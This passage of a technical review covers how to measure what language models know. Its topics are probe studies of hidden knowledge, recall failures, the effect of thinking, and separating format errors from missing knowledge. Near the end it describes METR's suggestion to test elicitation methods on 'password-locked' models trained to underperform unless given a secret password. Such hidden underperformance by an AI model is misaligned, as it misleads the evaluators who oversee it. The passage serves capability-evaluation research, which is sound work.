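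Pasternak prefers the other interpretation. A language model processes the text it receives and generates what follows, and it may use different knowledge for each. A prompt puts the sentence in the input, so it tests something like comprehension. A string probability measures how likely the model is to write the sentence, which is more like production. A person can understand a dialect without being able to speak it, and both abilities count as knowledge of the dialect.

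This proposal is reasonable, but the experiments don't establish it, because prompting also differs from measuring string probability in requiring an explicit judgment. A model could score well on the prompts because it understands stress, or because its training data included explanations of how "only" works and it can apply them when a question requires them.

An experimenter could separate these possibilities by leaving the stressed sentence in the input and asking nothing about it. The continuation "Her friend didn't get one" should be more probable after "Mary only gave her TEACHER a book" than after "Mary only gave her teacher a BOOK". A model that passed would be using the stress in its input without having to answer a question about it or produce any stress itself. Pasternak similarly suggests using prompts that don't ask about language at all. Models are trained far more on tasks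 such as writing code than on judging sentences, so a test built on such a task might also be easier for the small models that do worst on questions about grammar.

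## Facts a model stores but fails to state

A recall failure occurs when a model understands a question and answers in the required form, but gets a fact wrong even though it is stored in the model's weights. This is similar to the tip-of-the-tongue state, when people know a word but can't produce it. A recall failure looks the same as ignorance in a test score, and clearer instructions or more lenient scoring may not fix it.

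To show that a model failed to recall a fact, researchers need evidence that the model stores it. Some look for that evidence in the model's internal states, while others look for a different prompt that gets the model to state the fact.

### Ranking answers instead of checking one

Because a single reply varies with wording and chance, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, collected many possible answers to each question and gave every answer a score. Their measure, K, looks at all pairs made of one correct and one incorrect answer:

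K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs)

A model that ranks every pair correctly has a K of 1, and random scores would give about 0.5. The full definition also averages over all ways of phrasing the question, though the experiments used only one phrasing per question.

K depends on how the answers are scored. Three of the study's four scores used only output probabilities: the probability of the answer after the question, the same probability averaged per token, and a verification score. For the verification score, the researchers showed the model a proposed answer, asked whether it was correct, and read the probability of the letter that stood for "correct". The fourth score came from a probe that read the model's internal state after the question and answer. The researchers say a model has hidden knowledge if an internal score gives a clearly higher K than every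 score based on output probabilities.

One of their questions was "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The Volvo B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine that is also called the B58. These are the scores for Gemma 2 9B, a Google model:

| Answer | Correct? | Probability | Average per token | Verification | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | ≈ 0 | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.110 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
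| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.873 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.114 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | ≈ 0 | 0.036 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | no | ≈ 0 | 0.041 | ≈ 0 | 0.002 |
| **K** | | **3/8** | **2/8** | **5/8** | **8/8** |

Pairing each of the two correct answers with each of the four incorrect ones gives eight pairs. Plain probability ranks "Volvo" above every wrong answer except "BMW" and "Volvo Buses" above none, so K is 3/8. Averaging per token moves "BMW Group" above "Volvo", which lowers K to 2/8. In the verification column, "Volvo" scores higher than two wrong answers and "Volvo Buses" higher than three, so K is 5/8. "Volvo Buses" also ties with "BMW Group", but ties don't count. Only the probe ranks all eight pairs correctly.

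The example explains the measure well, but it is weak evidence of hidden knowledge. Both correct answers contain the word "Volvo", which is also in the question, so a rule that preferred answers sharing a word with the question would score 8/8 without using any facts about buses. The probe's scores are also all below 0.5, so all six answers would be labeled wrong if 0.5 were the dividing line. K depends only on the order of the scores, and "Volvo" is ahead of "BMW Group" by just 0.015.

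### Answers that never appeared in 1,000 attempts

In the full study, Gekhman and colleagues tested instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B on about 1,700 questions each. The questions asked who someone was married to, who wrote a book, which company made a product, or which label represented a musician. They chose these topics because the answers are hard to guess. For each question, they generated one answer by choosing the model's most probable token at each step, then sampled another 1,000. They added the correct answer from the database when it was missing, as it was for 64% of questions. Another language model judged which answers were correct.

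The probe gave a higher K than the best output-based score for every model and every type of question. On average, its K was 40% higher in relative terms. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama, where it was smaller because Llama's verification score was good. Verification was the best output-based score in all three models, so the models could often recognise a correct answer that they were unlikely to write.

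For 56% of the questions, none of the 1,000 sampled answers was correct. In some of these cases, the probe still ranked the correct answer above every wrong one once the researchers had added it. In the paper's introduction, such cases make up 9% of all questions. The results section gives 7.2%, counting only cases where the model gave the correct answer a probability below 0.01. That condition can hardly explain the difference, because an answer with a probability of 0.01 would be missing from 1,000 independent samples only about four times in 100,000. The 7.2% figure is safer to quote because the paper defines exactly what it counts.

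Luck doesn't explain either figure well. The paper's totals for the marriage questions average about 200 different answers per question, and a random order would seldom put the right one first.

Choosing the sampled answer that the probe scored highest improved accuracy only modestly, to an average of 23.7%, compared with 21.2% for the model's ordinary answer and 22.3% for the most probable sampled answer. A perfect selector would have reached 44.3%, so the probe often scored a wrong answer highest even when a correct one was available. When missing correct answers were added to the samples, the probe's accuracy rose to 32.0%. A large relative gap in K can therefore go with a small gain in accuracy, because a correct answer raises K by outscoring weaker wrong answers, even if it doesn't outscore them all.

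### What the probe might be reading

A probe might predict correctness by detecting that the model is unsure, rather than that it knows the fact, since models are more often wrong when they are unsure. K largely rules this out because it compares only answers to the same question. A signal that the question is difficult would affect every answer equally and leave their order unchanged.

Gekhman and colleagues also designed the training to avoid this problem. They trained the probe almost entirely on questions that the model answered correctly. For each question, they used the model's own answer as the correct example and sampled an incorrect one at a high temperature, which makes improbable tokens more common. If they had used whatever answers the model gave, the correct ones would mostly have come from questions where the model knew the answer, and the incorrect ones from questions where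 it didn't.

This choice creates another ambiguity, because the correct answer in every training pair was also the one the model preferred. The probe could therefore have learned to detect the preference instead of the truth. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) makes this objection to probes trained where models answer truthfully, since the labels for truth and for the model's own output are then identical. But a probe that only tracked the model's preference should have failed when that preference was wrong. In the bus example, the probe ranked "BMW", by far the most probable answer, second to last. The answers that never appeared in 1,000 samples are even better evidence that it tracked more than preference, because the probe ranked them first.

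The probe may also be responding to the answer itself, regardless of the question, which is harder to exclude. If most of the wrong spouses a model proposes are invented names, a probe that could tell real people from invented ones would often rank the true spouse first without any information about the marriage. The probe might have learned to do this from the high-temperature training examples, if many of them looked odd.

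Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, show that this kind of problem can be serious. They asked models to write logical conclusions and tried to predict which were correct. In a 4-billion-parameter model, ten visible features of the text, such as its length and completeness, predicted this better than a probe did, because the wrong conclusions were often fragments. In a separate test, the model had to judge whether a given conclusion followed from some premises. A probe ranked a valid conclusion above an invalid one 96% of the time, but it still did so 82% of the time when the researchers removed the premises, so much of what it detected was the plausibility of the conclusion alone. Researchers could run the same check on the marriage questions by giving the probe the names without the question and measuring how much of its K remains.

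Findings also differ on how general such probes are. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that probes for truthfulness transferred between collections of factual questions but not to other kinds of task. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), however, reports that probes trained on plain factual statements did better on MMLU than probes trained on MMLU itself. This disagreement matters less for *Inside-Out*, which trained and tested its probe on the same four kinds of question and removed overlapping facts, but it does mean that the probe's success there is not evidence of a general truth detector.

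### Three output scores out of many

Gekhman and colleagues say hidden knowledge exists only if the internal score beats every possible score based on output probabilities, but they tested only three such scores. They did not optimise their prompts, and they say a carefully written instruction might do much better. The probe, by contrast, was trained on 2,000 labelled questions. A better output-based score would narrow the gap, though a better probe could widen it again.

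Villuri and colleagues found a case where most of the apparent gap between a model's knowledge and its answers disappeared. Qwen3-0.6B judged 1,200 conclusions, half of them valid, and answered "yes" to all of them, so its accuracy was 50%. A probe ranked valid conclusions above invalid ones 96% of the time. The model gave "yes" a higher log probability than "no" for every conclusion, but the size of the difference still ranked valid conclusions above invalid ones 89% of the time. Requiring a larger difference before counting an answer as "yes" raised accuracy to 81%, and so did putting four worked examples in the prompt.

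That repair would not change K, because subtracting the same amount from every score leaves the ranking unchanged. The relevant comparison is between the two rankings, where the probe's lead over the output probabilities was 0.076 in the smallest model and 0.008 in one with 8 billion parameters, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For this task, the larger model's output contained nearly everything that a probe could find in the model. However, the prompt supplied the premises, so the model did not have to recall an obscure fact, and the result may not apply to questions about marriages and record labels.

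The verification prompt in *Inside-Out* also asked for the letter A or B instead of a word. Villuri and colleagues found that asking for arbitrary letters could almost completely reverse a model's ranking, because the model attached its judgment to the wrong letter. The models in *Inside-Out* clearly did better than that, but asking for "yes" or "no" would have been an easy additional test.

The study is good evidence that these three models held more information about correct answers than their usual outputs showed. It is still unknown how much of that information is inaccessible to every output-based method.

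### WikiProfile

Outsiders can't probe the strongest commercial models, so Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) looked for stored facts using prompts alone. The title of their paper, *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, refers to the two explanations of a wrong answer. The model either never stored the fact (an empty shelf) or can't retrieve it (a lost key).

Their benchmark, WikiProfile, contains 2,150 facts from Wikipedia with ten questions about each. One fact is that the bassist Bobby Paterson and three former members of Friends Again formed the band Love and Money. To test whether a model has stored it, the researchers supply the start of the article, typically about 100 words, and stop just before Paterson's name. The model either continues the text or answers a question about the missing name. The fact counts as encoded if the model succeeds at either task.

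To test whether the model knows the fact, the researchers remove the passage and ask four questions, all of which the model must pass. Two direct questions ask for the bassist, and two reverse questions ask for the band. One question in each pair stays close to Wikipedia's wording, and the other sounds more natural. Four more questions are multiple-choice versions of these.

Each of the 13 models answered every question eight times and passed if more than half of its gradable answers were correct. The researchers always tested encoding without thinking, but tested knowledge both with and without it. These are some of the results, as percentages of facts:

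| Model | Not encoded | Encoded, but not known even with thinking | Encoded, known only with thinking | Encoded and known without thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.6 | 10.9 | 14.9 | 72.2 |
| GPT-5 | 4.0 | 12.2 | 21.5 | 61.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.1 | 19.6 | 10.3 | 65.7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.1 | 31.6 | 8.6 | 36.2 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 85.2 | 13.0 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

(A few facts fall outside the table because a model knew them with thinking but failed both encoding tasks.)

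The strongest models encoded 95% to 98% of the facts. Without thinking, Gemini 3 Pro failed to recall about 26% of all the facts despite having encoded them, and GPT-5 failed to recall about 34%. Thinking recovered 58% of these facts for Gemini 3 Pro and 64% for GPT-5. Across the models trained to think, the share recovered ranged from 40% to 65%. With thinking, at most about 20% of the facts that the models had not encoded became known, which suggests that thinking mostly gives access to stored facts.

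In the Gemma family, the larger model is much better at recalling the facts it has encoded. The 27-billion-parameter model directly knew 47% of them (36.2 out of 76.4), while the 1-billion-parameter model directly knew only 6% (0.9 out of 14.3). Calderon and colleagues say that making a model larger increases what it stores but doesn't necessarily improve recall. The share of all facts lost to recall failure does rise with size in this family, but only because the larger model has more facts to recall.

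### How much of the gap comes from the definitions

A fact counts as encoded if the model passes at least one of two tasks, but as known only if it passes four out of four. This difference would produce a gap even if recall were no harder than completing the article. If the model passes each task independently with probability p, a fact counts as encoded with probability 1 − (1 − p)² and as known with probability p⁴. When p is 0.9, these probabilities are 99% and 66%, which are close to the measured figures even though the calculation assumes that every task is equally easy.

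A model that passes one task about a fact is more likely to pass the others. The definitions therefore create a smaller gap than they would if the tasks were independent, but they still create one. Calderon and colleagues justify their rules by arguing that one success is enough to show that a fact is stored, while real knowledge shouldn't depend on how someone asks. Each rule is reasonable for its purpose, but the difference between the two percentages isn't a pure measure of how hard recall is.

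The same caution applies to rare facts. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of the facts from the most visited Wikipedia pages and 94.5% of those from the least visited. It directly knew 84.6% of the encoded facts from the most visited pages and 63.3% of those from the least visited. Calderon and colleagues take the growth in the gap, from 5 points to 21, as a sign that rare facts are stored but hard to recall. In the simple model, however, the two encoding rates correspond to values of p of about 0.93 and 0.77, which give knowledge rates of 75% and 34%, so the rules alone could widen a gap of 5 points to about 40.

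Some of the study's results don't depend on this difference. On the direct questions alone, GPT-5 passed both for 82.9% of the facts it had encoded and failed at least one for about 17%. The measured benefit of thinking doesn't depend on it either, because the model had to pass the same four questions with and without thinking.

The encoding tests may also overestimate what models have stored. A hundred words about a band could help a model guess a name that it had not firmly stored. The researchers tried to exclude guessable answers, but they relied mainly on another language model to identify them. The tested facts come from Wikipedia, which developers probably include in training data, so the same models have probably stored less than 95% of the facts in an obscure archive.

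### Questions asked in reverse

Models often learn a fact in one direction only. A model trained on sentences of the form "A is B" may be unable to give A when asked about B. Researchers call this the reversal curse. In WikiProfile, a model might name Paterson as the bassist of Love and Money but fail to name the band he formed. GPT-5 passed both reverse questions for 74% of the facts it had encoded, 9 percentage points lower than for the direct questions.

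When the models could choose from four answers, reverse questions were no longer harder than direct ones. They were easier for nine of the 13 models and about equally hard for the other four. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models store the association in both directions but have difficulty recalling it in reverse.

The multiple-choice result doesn't quite show that the model has a link from the bassist to the band. With "Love and Money" among the options, the model can take each band in turn and check whether its bassist was Paterson. This requires the fact, but only in the direction the model learned it. Whether or not the reverse link exists, a low score on reverse questions is not evidence that the model lacks the facts.

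With thinking, GPT-5 gained 19 points on reverse questions and 12 on direct ones, which reduced the gap from 9 points to 2. The same explanation may apply here, because a model can supply its own options while thinking by listing some bands and considering their members.

### How thinking helps

It isn't obvious why thinking should help with questions like these, which need no calculation or chain of reasoning. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) studied this using models whose thinking can be switched on or off without changing the weights. They found two mechanisms in Gemini 2.5 Flash.

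The first is extra computation, since every additional token gives the network another round of processing before it answers. To isolate this effect, the researchers replaced the model's thinking with the sentence "Let me think." repeated until it was as long as the original. On SimpleQA-Verified, a set of 1,000 obscure factual questions, accuracy rose from 20.6% without thinking to 26.2% with this filler. On 1,000 questions of the kinds used in *Inside-Out*, it rose from 45.7% to 55.4%. Writing the sentence only once helped less, so the improvement didn't come just from switching to thinking mode. On SimpleQA-Verified, the benefit declined beyond about 2,000 tokens of filler.

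Real thinking scored 27.9% and 56.9% on nearly the same questions, so meaningless filler gave most of the benefit on a single attempt. Real thinking had a clearer advantage when the model could try many times and a question counted as solved if any attempt was right. This count also rewards varied guessing, but Calderon and colleagues found that models trained to think became more consistently correct, which more varied guesses would not explain.

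The second mechanism is factual priming, in which recalling related facts makes the answer easier to recall. The model misnamed the tenth king of Nepal when thinking was switched off, but got the name right when it could think and list the kings in order. The researchers then extracted the facts from its thinking, removed any that stated the answer, and supplied the rest in a prompt with thinking switched off. Given the first nine kings, the model correctly named the tenth. The same method worked across both sets of questions, and lists of facts helped considerably more than meaningless text of similar length.

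Thinking can help a model recall a fact, but false statements in the thinking may also lead it to a wrong answer. On SimpleQA-Verified, 41.4% of answers were correct when all the facts in the thinking were true, compared with 26.4% when at least one was false. Part of this difference arises because hard questions lead to both more false facts in the thinking and more wrong answers, but a smaller difference remained when Gekhman and colleagues compared attempts at the same question.

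### What a better prompt can recover

Rewording a question seems to recover few of these facts. Calderon and colleagues compared the two wordings of their questions in 104 statistical tests and found no significant difference. Gains and losses on individual facts could have cancelled out, but the result is consistent with Faghih and colleagues' study, in which only 6% of SimpleQA questions depended on wording.

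The encoding tests are themselves prompts, however, so for every recall failure in WikiProfile, at least one prompt gets the model to state the fact. That prompt contains the beginning of the right Wikipedia article. An examiner who already has the article can use it to show that the model stores the fact, but someone who wants to learn the fact usually doesn't have the article. Multiple choice has the same limitation, because someone must already have put the right answer on the list.

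Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, tested a much smaller hint. They gave 16 open models the first token of the correct answer and let them continue. They excluded one-token answers, which the hint would have given away completely. On English questions, the hint corrected between a fifth and a half of each model's errors. In checks on Llama 3.1, a generic opening made no difference, and a plausible but wrong first token lowered accuracy. The benefit therefore came from the correct token, not from starting the reply for the model.

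Part of the benefit may come from the information in the first token. Someone who learns that the host city of the 1900 Olympics starts with "P" may guess Paris without having known it. Sok and colleagues therefore took questions where the model gave the correct first token little probability, and compared that token with a wrong one that was about equally probable and suited the same type of answer. Four models continued the correct token more confidently in 60% to 67% of cases, compared with 50% by chance. This shows some recognition, but it is far from reliable.

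Without the hint, the models rarely found the right start. Sok and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B try 36 different first characters and keep the answer it was most confident about. For two-thirds of the questions, at least one of the 36 answers was correct, but the model was usually more confident in its own wrong start.

Thinking is the most useful change that doesn't require knowing the answer, but a prompt can't always produce its full benefit. GPT-4.1 and the Gemma models had no special training in thinking, so Calderon and colleagues had to ask them to reason step by step. GPT-4.1 improved modestly. The three larger Gemma models became more likely to give at least one correct answer in eight, but they were correct less consistently. For models that do have the training, the prompt or answer format helps mainly by leaving room for thinking. A test that requires an immediate answer will count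 as unknown many facts that the model could have recalled by thinking. For the strongest models on WikiProfile, these made up 15% to 22% of all facts, and the models could not recall another 11% or 12% even with thinking.

Further training can help a model state some of the remaining facts. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning, which here rewards a model's own correct answers, can make a model reliably recall facts that it previously recalled only occasionally. The training can only reward correct answers that the model produces, so it has almost nothing to reward if the model fails to produce a fact even once in 1,000 attempts, unless thinking or a hint helps the model produce it first.

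## How to tell a format failure from missing knowledge

Suppose a model has to answer chemistry questions by filling in a long JSON form, and it gets 30% of them right. The examiner wants to know how many of the wrong answers are due to the form and how many to gaps in the model's knowledge of chemistry. The checks below are ordered roughly from least to most work. The first two use replies the examiner already has, and the others need new runs or further training.

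| Check | Result that points to the format | Result that points elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Read the raw replies and rescore them | Many "wrong" replies contain the right answer | The answers really are wrong |
| Count unreadable and cut-off replies | They are common | They are rare |
| Put questions the model surely knows through the same format | The score falls on these too | The score stays near 100% |
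| Change the format and keep the content | The score rises by more than repeated runs vary | The score stays the same |
| Teach the format on unrelated content | The score on the real questions rises | The score stays the same |
| Use a less demanding test, corrected for guessing | It shows more knowledge than the original test | It shows no more |

### Rescoring the replies

Molfese, Moroni and colleagues found in *Right Answer, Wrong Score* (2025) that conventional scoring often underestimates models on multiple-choice tests. Requiring a set format makes answers easier to extract, but letting a model write freely can help it reason. Another language model can extract the answers from free text, but such extractors also make systematic errors.

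Conventional scoring can cost a model many marks. Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026), in *BERT-as-a-Judge*, gave 15 tests to 36 open models and told them to end with "Final answer:" and their answer. They then split the accuracy lost to a pattern-matching scorer into answers that it could not find and answers that it found but failed to match with the key. These are some of the losses, in percentage points:

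| Model and test | Not found | Found but not matched | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 70B, mathematics | 29.0 | 1.4 | 30.4 |
| Qwen-3 32B, multiple choice | 0.5 | 23.3 | 23.8 |
| Gemma-3 27B, answers from a passage | 0.0 | 28.7 | 28.7 |
| Gemma-3 27B, multiple choice | 0.1 | −0.2 | −0.1 |

(A negative number means that the scorer gave too many marks.)

Gemma followed the required format almost perfectly on the passage questions and still lost nearly 29 points, often because its responses were too wordy to match the answer key. On multiple choice, the scorer moved Qwen-3 32B down about 18 places among the 36 models. Another language model assigned the "true" marks. Its marks matched human judgments in 97.5% of 3,212 cases, so errors in them are unlikely to explain losses this large.

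Scorers can also misread numbers. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) examines a mathematics scorer that treats every full stop as a decimal point. In German, "2.000" means two thousand, but a scorer that drops the zeros after the stop would read it as 2. The paper points out that this can lower scores in French and German, which could make a model look worse at mathematics in those languages than it is. On MATH-500, about a third of the format tax that Lee and colleagues first measured also came from a program failing to recognise equivalent answers.

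A language model can read the replies instead, if people check a sample of its readings. In *Reasoning Gets Harder for LLMs Inside A Dialogue* (2026), a model extracted answers correctly 95% to 99% of the time, depending on the task, and the researchers corrected statistically for the remaining errors. Suppose an automatic scorer gives a model 70% on the whole test, but on a sample of 200 replies it gives 68% where people give 72%. The scorer's result is 4 points too low on the sample, so the simplest correction adds 4 points to the score for the whole test, making it 74%.

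### Replies without a usable answer

Some replies contain no usable answer, and the score depends on how the examiner treats them. Suppose only 40 of 100 replies to a four-option test are readable, and 30 of those are correct. If the examiner counts the other 60 as wrong, the model scores 30%. If the examiner assigns each a random option, as *ABCD* (2026) does when a model gives no answer, the expected score is 45%. If the examiner leaves them out, as *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) does, the score is 75%.

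None of these rules is reliable when the scorer can't read many of the replies. Llama-3 70B put more than 60% of its mathematics answers in the wrong format, but the scorer's failure to find answers lowered its score by only 29 points, so fewer than half of the unreadable replies contained a correct answer. Counting them all as wrong would understate the model's mathematical ability by about as much as counting them all as right would overstate it.

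Extraction failures are often too rare to matter. In *ABCD*, most models met the first and strictest extraction rule in over 95% of their replies. *In LLM Reasoning, there is Irrationality on top of Value Misalignment* (2026) failed to extract an answer from fewer than 0.1% of replies on GSM8K. On the harder MATH test, most extraction failures occurred because the model never put a final answer in the required box, not because the program misread a formula. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* checked 500 replies by hand and found that its program had extracted an answer from 98.7%. Even a better program could not have recovered an answer from some of the others, which gave several contradictory answers or repeated one character endlessly.

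If few replies are unreadable, they can't explain a low score, but the format still might. In Tam and colleagues' JSON test, GPT-3.5 Turbo lost nearly 27 points on GSM8K although almost all of its JSON was valid.

Another warning sign is a score lower than the model would get by always giving the same answer. *Text Analytics Evaluation Framework* (Shi, Ousidhoum and Camacho-Collados, 2026) asked models questions about collections of social media posts and allowed only "yes", "no" or a number as a reply. On the yes-or-no questions about one hate speech dataset, Qwen-3 4B scored 0.230 on a scale from 0 to 1, but a constant answer would have scored 0.347. A model that just doesn't know the answers should not do that badly. It may be breaking the reply rules or making some systematic error, so someone should read its replies before drawing conclusions about its ability.

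### Questions the model surely knows

To measure what a format costs, an examiner can use it for questions that the model almost always answers correctly without it. In the chemistry example, these known items might include the symbol for oxygen, while the target items are the questions the examiner cares about. Suppose the scores are:

| Questions | Free-form | In the JSON form |
|---|---|---|
| Known items | 97% | 62% |
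| Target items | 48% | 30% |

If the form spoils the same share of correct answers in both sets, the expected score on the target items is

expected score = free-form score × (known items in the form / known items free-form)

which gives 48 × 62/97, or about 31%. The measured score was 30%, so the form explains nearly all of the drop from 48%. It does not explain the 52% of target items that the model gets wrong even in free-form. Of the 70 wrong answers per 100 questions in the form, about 18 are due to the form and 52 to something else. That could be missing knowledge, a failure to recall a stored fact, or a difficulty common to both versions, such as unclear wording.

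The form can only spoil answers that would otherwise have been right, and the target items have half as many of those as the known items. Subtracting the full 35 points that the known items lost would therefore predict too low a score for the target items, 13%.

The match between 31% and 30% is also less exact than it looks. If each set has 100 questions and the four scores are independent, random variation alone gives the prediction a 95% range of about 23% to 39%. With 1,000 questions in each set, the range is about 28% to 33%.

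Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) used much the same logic in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* to study why models fail at long tasks. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned a number to each of 100 words. At every turn, the model received a word, added its number to a running total, and wrote the total between two answer tags. The models had to do this without writing out their reasoning first. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn, so they understood the task and could use the tags. Yet even the best of them, Qwen3 32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake.

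The models did badly at keeping the total correct over many turns. Format errors were not the main cause, since only about 10% of samples broke the format, except with Qwen3 8B. Missing knowledge was not the cause either, because the prompt included the dictionary, and the models were nearly perfect when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add two numbers.

The exception was Qwen3 8B, which often wrote "39 + 51 = 90" between the tags, where only the total was allowed. The model was using the extra tokens to work out the sum, which the experiment was designed to prevent. A looser scoring rule could have treated this as a format error and accepted the reply, but that would have changed the ability being tested.

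### When a format costs hard questions more

The prediction of 31% assumes that the form reduces performance equally on easy and hard questions, but it may affect hard questions more. They usually need more working, so their answers are more likely to reach a token limit, as Claude Haiku 4.5's did in Fan's long JSON form. A question about the symbol for oxygen needs almost no working, so it would not reveal this problem.

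The model also favors the right answer by a wider margin on easy items, so a bad format is less likely to change its answers to them. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a known item 95 times the probability of the best wrong answer, but only twice the probability for a target item. If the format makes wrong answers five times as likely relative to right ones, the odds become 19 to 1 for the known item and 2 to 5 for the target item. The model still answers the first correctly but now tends to get the second wrong. Accuracy on known items would barely drop, and the examiner would wrongly conclude that the model doesn't know the chemistry.

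One solution is to choose known items whose answers are as long and complicated as those to the target questions. A better one is to keep the target questions and put the missing facts in the prompt, so the model doesn't need to know them but still has to answer in the same format.

Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran (2026), in *ListQA*, did this with 9,045 questions whose answers are lists of three to ten items, such as the songs by Bruno Mars that were nominated for a certain award. Some questions also ask for details about each item, in a list with sub-points. The score, from 0 to 100, combines how many of the right items a model gives with how many of its items are right. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran compared scores from memory with scores when the prompt included the relevant Wikipedia page, and left the formatting instructions unchanged:

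| Model | From memory | With the page |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.6 | 84.7 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 16.0 | 80.5 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 3.3 | 37.6 |

Giving Opus the page raised its score by 50 points. The page would not have helped much with a format problem, so most of the failure came from facts that Opus did not have or could not recall. The format accounted for at most about 15 points, and that figure also includes mistakes in reading the page. GPT-5.4's results support the same conclusion, because it produced the right kind of list for 87% of questions but scored only 36.5 from memory.

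The smallest model, Ministral 3 3B, still lost more than 60 points when given the facts, so its score from memory reflects both gaps in its knowledge and serious trouble reading or organising facts. Someone who tested only Opus and assumed that the format lowered every model's score equally would miss this.

### Changing the format or teaching it

An examiner can also ask the same questions in a different format. The new version should give the same instructions and allow replies of the same length, since Fan found that a detailed prose prompt can lower a score even without JSON. If the score rises by more than it varies between identical runs, the original format made the test underestimate the model's ability.

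Changing the format can only reveal a format failure if the new version still tests the whole ability. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* reports that models often make logical errors in proofs that they reject when shown the same step on its own. This shows that they can recognise the error, but not that the proof format caused it, because writing a proof also requires planning ahead and keeping track of what has been established, while judging a single step doesn't.

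The examiner could also separate the two explanations by teaching the format, for example by putting five completed forms about cooking in front of each chemistry question. If the chemistry score rises, the model had trouble with the form, because cooking examples contain no chemistry. If only chemistry examples help, they may be teaching chemistry or showing what sort of chemical answer is wanted. Longer training of the kind Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used could also teach facts, and practice questions with invented content would avoid that risk.

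Sinha and colleagues taught the models their format this way, using a separate dictionary in which an apple was worth 5 and a banana 0. The models still lost track of the total, which is further evidence that the answer tags were not the main problem.

### An easier test, corrected for guessing

The last check is a less demanding test of the same knowledge, such as multiple choice instead of a written answer. Guessing inflates the score on such a test, so a raw comparison would be misleading. If a model knows a share K of the answers and picks at random among m options for the rest, its score S is

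S = K + (1 − K)/m

Solving for K gives

K = (S − 1/m) / (1 − 1/m)

Suppose the model in the chemistry example scores 61% with four options. Then K is (0.61 − 0.25)/0.75 = 48%, the same as its free-form score, so the easier test gives no evidence of additional knowledge. If it scores 76%, K is 68%, which is 20 percentage points above its free-form score and suggests that the model can recognise some answers it can't write.

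That 20% may be too high. A model that can rule out two of the four options whenever it doesn't know the answer has a 50% chance of guessing correctly. A score of 76% then corresponds to a K of only 52%.

Models can also sometimes work out the answer from the options alone. *Improving Score Reliability of Multiple Choice Benchmarks with Consistency Evaluation* (2025) cites one study in which models answered a considerable number of multiple-choice items without seeing the questions, and another that found little consistency between multiple-choice and open answers. *Choices Speak Louder than Questions* warns that the options can influence a model's choice more than its understanding of the question does. A simple precaution is to run the test once with the questions removed and use that score in place of 1/m. If the model gets 40% from the options alone, a score of 76% gives a K of (0.76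 − 0.40)/0.60 = 60%, and the advantage over the free-form score shrinks from 20 points to 12.

Random guessing is a crude assumption. In *Every Wrong Answer Counts*, Fei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a statistical model of how 189 language models answered 31,554 multiple-choice questions. It accounts for which wrong option each language model preferred, its preference for certain answer positions, and a fallback behaviour that changes with the difficulty of the question. It predicted unseen answers better than methods that recorded only right and wrong. This shows that wrong answers contain information that the simple correction discards, but it doesn't show how much the fallback matters, because the improvement comes from the statistical model as a whole.

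### Whether any failure can be excused

Proving that a model lacks knowledge might seem impossible, because its defenders can always blame a failure on some other demand of the task. Dentella and colleagues made this complaint about the grammar tests.

The claim that a task demand caused the errors is testable. If the JSON format caused them, the model should do worse in JSON even on questions whose answers it knows, and its score should recover when the format is removed. In the chemistry example, removing the format corrected 18 wrong answers per 100 questions and left the other 52 wrong. Anyone who attributes those 52 to a different demand has to name that demand and test it.

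The evaluation organisation METR has published criteria that make such excuses harder to invent. METR (2024) calls a failure "spurious" if it has little to do with underlying ability and a small fix would remove it. It gives simple formatting mistakes and faulty automatic scoring as examples. According to its guidelines, a spurious failure in a model's behaviour should have these features:

- An attentive person with no knowledge of the subject could spot and correct it.
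- It occurs repeatedly, and mostly in the same direction.
- A fix that works on one set of tasks works on nearly all others.

A missing bracket meets all of these conditions. A wrong boiling point fails the first, because only someone who knows or looks up the right value could correct it. METR classes such errors as "real" failures.

The guidelines also limit when researchers can look for reasons to discount a failure. Researchers first study the model's failures on practice tasks and try to fix them. They then run the model on separate test tasks, where they may still fix spurious failures but not real ones. Another team can check the records to see whether the researchers classified the failures properly. METR describes these recommendations as reasoned guesses, because it had not tested whether the categories work as expected.

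Researchers can also check whether their methods can find hidden ability. METR suggests trying them on a "password-locked" model, which is trained to perform badly unless the prompt contains a secret password. If the methods uncover the ability without the password, then failing to find hidden ability in another model is stronger evidence that it has none. Testing cannot rule out every demand that might be hiding a model's knowledge, but each well-chosen fix that makes no difference strengthens the case that the model lacks it.

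### Whether easy tests give too much credit

The opposite objection is that an undemanding test may credit a model with knowledge that no user could get out of it. A model that assigns the right answer a probability of only 2% can pass a forced choice, as in the puzzle about the chair and the coat, but it will rarely give a user that answer. METR acknowledges that its method can similarly overestimate a model's capabilities if researchers treat real failures as spurious.

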